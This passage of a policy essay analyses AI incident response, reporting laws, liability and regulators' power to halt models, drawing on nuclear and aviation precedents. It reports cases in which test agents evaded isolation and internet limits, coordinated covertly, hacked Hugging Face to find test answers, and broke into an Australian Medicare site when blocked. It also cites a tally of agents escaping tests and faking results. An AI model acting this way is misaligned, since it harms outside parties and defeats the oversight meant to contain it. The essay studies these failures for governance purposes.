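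The defence is much weaker for multi-agent harm. Each lab can reasonably limit its plan to its own agents, but if every lab does so, no plan covers the interactions between their agents. One expert in the survey saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks, which controls on individual systems could address. That may be true of a swarm of agents that carries out cyberattacks, since a lab can stop its own agents from hacking. But such controls don't help with the two pricing agents, because neither does anything that a test of that agent alone would flag.

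Waiting until the risk is better understood might also be sensible, because a premature rule could require the wrong tests. But waiting adds to the delay when legislation is slow. Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. A legislature could avoid some of the delay by deciding now who should study the problem and leaving the detailed rules until later.

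Labs include theft by a state in their plans and say what they cannot do about it, so the defence for omitting a risk hardly applies. This is how a careful author should handle a task beyond its means. The remaining question is whether a government will accept the task.

Researchers and civilian regulators can each have a defensible reason to leave out military AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges that military uses bring serious risks, but omits them in keeping with its research focus. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes because defence is mainly the responsibility of national governments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications, but had reversed course by 2026 and were seeking defence partnerships. If researchers and civilian regulators leave the subject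 to others, responsibility for the risk most likely falls to the armed forces, which also create it and whose plans outsiders may not be allowed to read.

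## Who acts when prevention fails

Most of the promises examined so far concern prevention, such as testing a model, guarding its weights or holding back its release. If prevention fails, several organisations may have to act within hours, and some may never have dealt with each other. Mengesha, who proposed the registry of "if-then" plans, argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect this joint response.

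### The case for preparing together

Mengesha gives labs credit for clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and monitoring after release. But the triggers work inside one company and treat each type of hazard separately. A cloud provider or a ministry can't use them to work out what a lab would do in an emergency or what it would need from others. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to make itself more capable. The lab might not know whether to call this an emergency, and the companies whose computers might be running the copy would have no agreed way to find out.

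Mengesha still considers prevention the best investment against existential risk, but argues that it cannot be perfect. A safeguard that works 99% of the time would fail in about ten of every thousand dangerous situations, and someone would have to respond to those failures.

Preparing for failure is a bad investment for whoever pays for it. The costs fall on the few companies that have to slow development, restrict a product or keep staff on standby, while the benefits go to everyone whose systems might otherwise be damaged. Suppose a response team costs a lab $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which only $2 million would have fallen on the lab. The lab loses $8 million by paying for the team. If the other $48 million is spread evenly over 1,000 organisations, each gains $48,000 and may never notice. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player would act if it knew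 that nobody else would, but this lab would not, because it would still lose money.

Labs have other reasons not to commit publicly to a crisis plan. A company that publishes exactly what it would do gives up room to bargain with regulators and rivals. It also has to choose what would trigger the plan. False alarms from a trigger set too low will create pressure to relax it, while a trigger set too high can let harm build up unnoticed.

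Mengesha's remedies come from other dangerous fields:

- **Commitments made in advance.** The International Health Regulations oblige countries to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time, before anyone is sure how serious they are.
- **Shared protocols.** The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to agree on what "serious" means in the middle of one.
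- **Standing meeting places.** In the United States, a designated federal agency for each critical sector regularly brings together the companies that run it.

A basic version for AI would need only a set of scenarios, regular exercises, willing participants and a body to review their plans. It could start within one country. Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they cannot carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone feel safer than they are. She still thinks it is better to start now with an imperfect arrangement than to wait for a perfect one.

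Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how much difference such arrangements would make.

### Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the dates.

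| Date | Who noticed or learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alarm |
| 27 June | An alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who traced it to a hacking test | They advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
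| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face | The agents continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI | It began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
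| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role | OpenAI shut down the models involved over the following days |

OpenAI ran the tests, so it was responsible for containing the agents, and it had three chances to do so before the attack. Hugging Face was responsible for its own servers, and it noticed the intrusion itself. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the threat was over and the FBI knew about it well before OpenAI noticed. None of the plans discussed in earlier sections entitled anyone outside OpenAI to hear about the alarms in May, June or early July.

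Some of this supports Mengesha. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. They learned this only on 20 July, when OpenAI was investigating its own alert from the day before and found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. A standing venue where companies compared such evidence might have helped them make the connection a day or two sooner. But it would not have helped with the larger failure, because OpenAI could not warn anyone about agents it didn't know had escaped. The most important warning was one that part of OpenAI needed to give another part. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

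Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days investigating at OpenAI without payment. They confirmed that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. But they mostly examined events from 7 to 13 July, and METR (2026) lists the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies as out of scope. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The public still depends largely on OpenAI to learn who knew what inside the company before the attack.

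### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked another internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When an Australian government website blocked its access to some of the information, the agent broke into the site. The site belongs to Services Australia and publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

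Most of the sequence comes from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Australian time.

| Date | Who noticed or learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the breach | Nothing |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team found it while reviewing old test and training runs | It investigated further |
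| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for reports of security flaws | Nobody at Services Australia read the email that day |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff found the email in a daily check | They began to assess it |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the flaw | It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Sam Altman |
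| 24 September | Albanese told the public | The government set up a taskforce |

News of the breach took about 93 days to reach Albanese's office. Nobody knew about it for the first 54 days, and OpenAI then knew for 30 days before the Australian government did. The message took another nine days to pass through the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had even met Altman about a week before the email arrived.

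Services Australia was responsible for protecting the website, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would also examine why its systems had missed the breach. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell anyone. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report a break-in by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

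The agency's own record makes OpenAI's delay look less unusual. A 2025 audit, described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, found that Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator. The auditor also recommended requiring other organisations to tell the agency promptly about breaches involving Medicare numbers, but that would not have covered this case because the agent apparently took none. Data breach laws mostly protect personal information, and an agent can break into a government computer without accessing any.

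Mengesha's argument fits this incident much better than it fits the first one. A prior promise to report within a few days of discovery could have removed most of the 30 days, and an agreed contact in the government could have removed most of the nine, but neither would have shortened the first 54 days.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

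### What labs have to report

Fortune (2026) stated in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. That is too sweeping, because California's SB 53 has required labs to report "critical safety incidents" since January. But the law recognises only four kinds:

1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
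2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

The Medicare breach fits none of these. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a lab that wanted to avoid reporting such an attack could reasonably argue that the agents broke through the controls without deceiving anybody, or that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

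The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It must then send updates until it has resolved the incident. These rules apply most clearly to models on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, although a version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

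| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the recipient must then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police | Review the report and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary |
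| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No set response, though the Commission can investigate and order changes |
| US–China hotline | Whatever either government decides to raise | None found | The other government | None found |
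| Australia's planned law | Cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI | Not yet set | The government | Not yet set |

New York's RAISE Act will add a deadline of 72 hours from January 2027.

All the reporting deadlines in force start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack within two days of the decisive alert, so even the strictest deadline would have made little difference. For the Medicare breach, a 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by about two weeks. A drawback of starting the clock at discovery is that a lab that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI had something to tell Australia only because it had chosen to search through billions of old runs.

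In September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to contact each other about AI incidents. A hotline helps a government that has decided to call, but a duty to call has to be established separately. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, but only in 1971 did they agree to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI hotline also depends on domestic reporting rules. If the Hugging Face agents had broken into a Chinese company, the White House could not have warned Beijing before 19 July, because OpenAI itself did not know before then.

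The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### After the report arrives

Even when a lab reports on time, somebody still has to find out whether its account is true, warn others who may be at risk, and decide whether the model must be stopped. No rule in force firmly gives these jobs to anyone but the lab.

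The clearest example of a responsibility gap is in investigating incidents. California's emergency office must review a report but doesn't have to send investigators, and the European Commission can choose whether to investigate. According to Fortune, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which agents took over a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. In August, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI with questions about its incidents. He called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for, but a single member of Congress can't compel a company to do so. METR's six days at OpenAI depended on an invitation. It has called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training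 data and the models.

Australia's police could have investigated the Medicare breach, but they said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government was best placed to file a report, and Albanese had said in September that it would seek urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to police.

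The lab is also left to identify and warn other possible victims. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI contacted the maker of the software its agents had exploited and identified other services the agents had entered. Its wider review then uncovered the Medicare breach. But the rules don't require a lab to keep searching once it has reported one incident, or the recipient of a report to ask other labs whether the same thing has happened to them.

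Deciding whether a model must stop may be the most important of these jobs. On 5 July OpenAI discovered a serious compromise of its own systems, and two days later it restarted the tests. The next day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI alone had decided to restart, and the leaders who handled the incident had not grasped the significance of the agents' message board. After the attack, OpenAI shut the models down and stopped training them, but it still kept the decision about when it would be safe to resume. The European Commission could order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that power is poorly suited to stopping a test inside a laboratory.

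Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems apply, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident will have seven days to take appropriate measures. The Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models contain no equivalent duty to respond.

### Whether the system learned

A more reassuring reading of these events is that companies and governments are learning from them, much as aviation became safe by learning from accidents. Hugging Face contained the attack, the Medicare breach had minor direct effects, and OpenAI disclosed both. OpenAI called the first a "warning shot", put much more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning, isolated its tests more strictly and centralised its incident response. Within months, six companies had signed the White House Accord and OpenAI had agreed to admit embedded evaluators. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations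 of a rapid review and now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report.

Much of this is right. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might never have looked for the Medicare breach, and Australia might not be writing a law. The labs also support a duty to report, which suggests they don't find it especially threatening.

But the second incident also shows that OpenAI had learned too little from the first, improving its defences faster than its practice of telling people about breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 26 August it published its long account of the Hugging Face attack, with a plan to improve its handling of incidents. It had still not told Australia, and took another two weeks to send an email to a public mailbox. Altman later admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul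 Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

The limited damage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depended more on the agents' goals than on anyone's plan. The agents were trying to get answers to a test in one case and health statistics in the other. If they had been trying to destroy data, Hugging Face would have had much less time to respond, and nobody would have been watching the Medicare website.

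Learning from accidents works when they are small enough to survive and slow enough to interrupt. Mengesha doubts that AI accidents will stay small enough, and the events of 2026 suggest they may not be slow enough. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one foothold to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours.

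## Rules that assign a risk to someone

OpenAI decided when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because no rule set a deadline or named a person to contact. Older dangerous industries have more experience with rules that assign risks. Nuclear law makes a plant's operator responsible for its safety. Aviation regulators let manufacturers do some of the inspections. Several industries share the cost of harm that no single company can be made to pay for, and some regulators can keep a product off the market. Most of these arrangements have failed badly at least once, and people drafting AI laws can learn from those failures.

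### The operator answers for safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) begin with the rule that prime responsibility for safety rests with whoever runs the plant or activity that creates the radiation risk, usually the licence holder. The licence holder can hire one firm to design the cooling system and another to guard the gate, and both have duties of their own, but it cannot delegate its prime responsibility to them. The next principle gives the state a separate duty to maintain a legal framework with an independent regulator.

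The two duties fit together well because an operator can't excuse a bad design by saying the regulator approved it, and a regulator can't skip inspections on the grounds that the operator is responsible. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that a nuclear operator stays liable for harm outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to remain responsible in the same way. A lab that guarded its model weights poorly would then be responsible for harm a thief caused with them.

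Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japanese law made the plant's licence holder, TEPCO, responsible for the risk, and a regulator oversaw it. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, whose defences were designed for about six. It commissioned more research instead of building a higher wall. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did not force TEPCO to act. Neither had much reason to look for bad news. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even though procedures were formally correct.

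The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and separated the two jobs. The leading proposals for AI would partly repeat the mistake of combining them, because they give the power to stop a model to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business.

Prime responsibility also depends on a licence that the state can refuse or take away. The main AI bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would only create a registration scheme. A large developer would have to file a statement naming its owners and a contact, and pay a fee, but it wouldn't have to show that its models were safe. The penalty for developing a model without registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

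Even a real licence would suit some AI risks better than others. A nuclear operator controls its reactor for as long as the reactor runs, whereas a lab gives up control of its model when it publishes the weights. A nuclear licence holder is also responsible only for its own plant. A similar rule for AI would work for stolen weights or an escaped agent, but it would make no one responsible if two pricing agents, each safe on its own, together kept prices high.

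### The manufacturer inspects for the regulator

No airline in the United States can fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that it would need roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

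Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. A panel of international aviation authorities, the Department of Transportation's inspector general and a committee of the House of Representatives investigated how the FAA came to certify the aircraft.

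They found that the FAA had relied on Boeing to point out which features were new or dangerous. Boeing presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system. Boeing originally let the software move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The officials in charge of pilot training still thought the lower limit applied when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual.

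Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in the system and react within about four seconds, an assumption that the regulations and guidance allowed. But one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. After the crashes, Boeing's chief executive defended the company by saying that it had followed the certification process. Boeing was treating the regulator's approval as evidence of safety, even though that approval rested largely on what Boeing had told the regulator.

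About 1,500 Boeing employees did work on the FAA's behalf, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's software standards as a model for AI because the standards require companies to document every stage of development and let authorities audit it. They argue that these rules helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, is a difficult case for their recommendation because it worked as specified, and the specification was wrong. An audit that compares an AI lab's conduct with the lab's own framework could likewise miss a mistake in the framework.

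The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well. Developers above a certain size would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also need an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. The government would license these organisations and revoke the licence of any that verified models which proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

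The bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, so losing their licence would be almost the only penalty they face. Developers would also choose and hire their own evaluators. A company could look for the most lenient organisation on the government's list, and the government would notice only if its own staff understood the models well enough.

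### Sharing the cost of harm with no culprit

People who suffer harm can already sue a careless company. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts do not excuse a company just because its whole industry was equally careless. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner liable for going to sea without a working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the value of the cargo. A lab could therefore be negligent for omitting a cheap safeguard that none of its rivals had adopted.

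In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that courts should divide responsibility according to fault, and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. But a fault-based rule leaves some harm uncompensated. Nobody may have been careless, the party at fault may be bankrupt, or investigators may be unable to tell whose model caused the damage. Residual liability assigns the cost of this harm to a group of companies in advance.

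American nuclear law has assigned the risk of accidents to reactor operators for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. The total comes to about $16 billion, and victims depend on Congress for anything beyond that. Kierans and colleagues note that limiting what the industry pays does not limit the damage an accident can do.

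Courts have also created shared liability after harm has occurred. In the 1970s many women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but they could not show which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

Suppose AI agents built on several labs' models cause $10 billion of damage, and courts can trace $4 billion of it to one careless lab, which pays that amount. Four labs then split the other $6 billion in proportion to their revenue. If they earn 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of their combined revenue, they pay $2.4 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.2 billion and $600 million.

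Suppose each lab could buy a safeguard for $100 million that cuts the expected untraceable damage by $300 million. Under this rule, the lab with a 20% share would save only $60 million, so it would rather not buy the safeguard. Only the largest lab would save more than it spent. But if all four labs buy it, expected damage falls by $1.2 billion, and even the smallest lab saves $120 million. Every lab then has a reason to want a common standard and to check that its rivals meet it.

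The American nuclear industry did something similar after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their insurer came to use the institute's ratings. Operators feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. They would also have shared the cost of an accident, though that was probably not their main reason.

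A shared fund can fail without drawing much attention. The American Superfund programme taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up polluted sites whose owners had disappeared or could not pay. Congress let the taxes lapse in 1995, the trust fund ran down, and ordinary taxpayers took over most of the cost of those sites. The cleanup was still funded, but polluters had less reason to prevent pollution. Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022.

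For AI, a legislature would have to decide who belongs to the group, and whether it includes foreign labs and developers that give their models away. Shares based on revenue are simple but make careful companies subsidise careless ones. Shares based on risk would be fairer if there were a way to measure each company's risk. No fund can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them or bankrupts the whole industry. Residual liability best suits large but survivable harm, such as a cyberattack by AI agents from several companies.

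### What happens when nobody decides

An aircraft can't fly without a certificate, even if the FAA is late in reviewing it. This default matters for AI because a regulator will often be late and nearly always unsure. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names the FAA as the template for AI regulation and proposes that government block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. But the detailed plan Anthropic published that month has the opposite default, allowing a lab to release a model unless someone stops it.

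Anthropic (2026) set out this plan in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. A government agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
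- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Most of the grounds for these actions concern missing or poor evidence, so the agency would only have to prove that nobody had checked a model properly, not that the model was dangerous.

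The framework then offers legislators several ways to limit the agency. They could require it to go to court for every remedy. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, in which case government scientists who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing if the outside evaluator had done the job properly and disagreed.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is weaker. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which summarises Politico's report of 16 October, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an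 escape from its developer's control.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz collects reactions from people who had read the bill. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He thought the bill might make it harder than it already is for a court to stop a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill pretty reasonable and liked its requirement that evaluators work at a lab continuously, but he was surprised that they would need no government licence. He expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

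Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses it. He also said the draft had improved since June, because a court could now halt a lab's internal use of a model, and labs would have to report when a model broke out of containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz conceded that covering internal use was a big improvement, but he still thinks officials must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

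The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to that. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to court, based on a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary wouldn't have to warn the developer first if the danger was too urgent.

The suspension then ends unless the government acts in time. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order ends seven days after the decision or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can switch the model back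 on, and the government can't issue another provisional order based on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings each time.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What they must show | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | The model stays in use, but a missing evaluation is itself a reason to act |
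| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | An imminent catastrophe from one of three causes | The model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary case at first, then adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophe | The model stays in use, and a suspension expires |

OpenAI's blueprint is more permissive than any of these. CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. An older Senate bill is stricter than the blueprint. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes the bill's requirement that developers give the government information about their systems before release. A lab that supplied nothing would have to wait, although supplying information is much easier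 than proving safety.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test with an unreleased model.

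It is hard to tell which of these rules might become law. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a Senate bill about catastrophic risks, but the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Trump as bristling at anything that could hinder the industry.

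### A speed-up that nobody can measure well

Recursive self-improvement is a hard test for all these rules, because the danger may grow for months before anyone can point to an incident. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from well below the doubling specified in the company's own threshold to far above it. Another lab could find a similar result next year and want to keep going.

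If that lab held a licence and had prime responsibility, it would have to satisfy a regulator that it understood how fast its research was accelerating and could control the results, even without an agreed measure. This would give labs a strong incentive to pay for better measures. But the regulator would still need a way to judge the lab's claims, and at first it would have little evidence except the lab's own data.

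Supervised delegation could supply more of that data by having evaluators inside the lab report to an agency on unreleased models and internal research. The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards this by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The history of the 737 MAX suggests how such delegation could fail. If the agency adopted the lab's own index of capabilities and the lab then changed how it used AI in research, officials might keep relying on a number that no longer measured what they thought it did.

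Residual liability would help the least. Faster research does not injure anyone by itself, so labs would have no damages to share until something else went wrong, and by then payment might come too late. Labs that expected to share damages would have some reason to inspect one another's research, but this would require competitors to reveal their most valuable secrets. Nuclear operators had less of this problem because they mostly sold electricity in different regions.

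The power to stop a model would not by itself cover an alarming rate of progress, because the current bills define danger too narrowly. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, in terms of a single incident involving a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape from control. The Secretary could order a lab to stop using a model in its research only by linking that research to an imminent incident.

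Anthropic's June framework would do better because it lists automated research as a risk. Under that framework, an agency could act if an evaluator judged the risk significant, or if the lab had not arranged a proper evaluation. The October draft of the bill Anthropic had been circulating reportedly left automated research out of the grounds for halting a model. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. That announcement alone would not have allowed a judge to act under the bill.

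Anthropic seems to have noticed the gap. Cimino said in October that the company would explore policies for adjusting the pace of the whole industry, and in November Amodei included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among his principles for legislation. Mowshowitz reports that eight states are suing OpenAI and want a judge to forbid it from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that these are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that, so the order would in effect ban OpenAI alone from creating such models indefinitely.

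A better default would depend on why the evidence is missing. If a lab has not measured its acceleration, or will not show an evaluator the data, it should have to wait. If it has handed over everything the rules require and the regulator is slow, it should be able to continue after a fixed period, unless the regulator persuades a court to extend the wait. Whoever could supply the missing evidence or decision would bear the consequences of not doing so. This rule would still sometimes be wrong. A lab could submit everything required for a model that is dangerous, so the fixed period would need to be long enough for a competent agency to discover the danger.

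### The price of having an owner

A regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge may come to see problems as they do. This happened in different ways at Japan's nuclear agency and at the FAA. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an AI agency that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party involved, which will usually be a lab. It suggests that government staff could run the assessments themselves, since there are only about five frontier labs. Public consultation before each change to binding rules would also help, though both measures would slow the agency down.

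The opposite danger is a regulator that uses its power too readily or against the wrong people. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls then forced it to cut off access to two models from 12 June until the end of the month. Bullock, who thinks the draft bill is too weak, accepts that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse.

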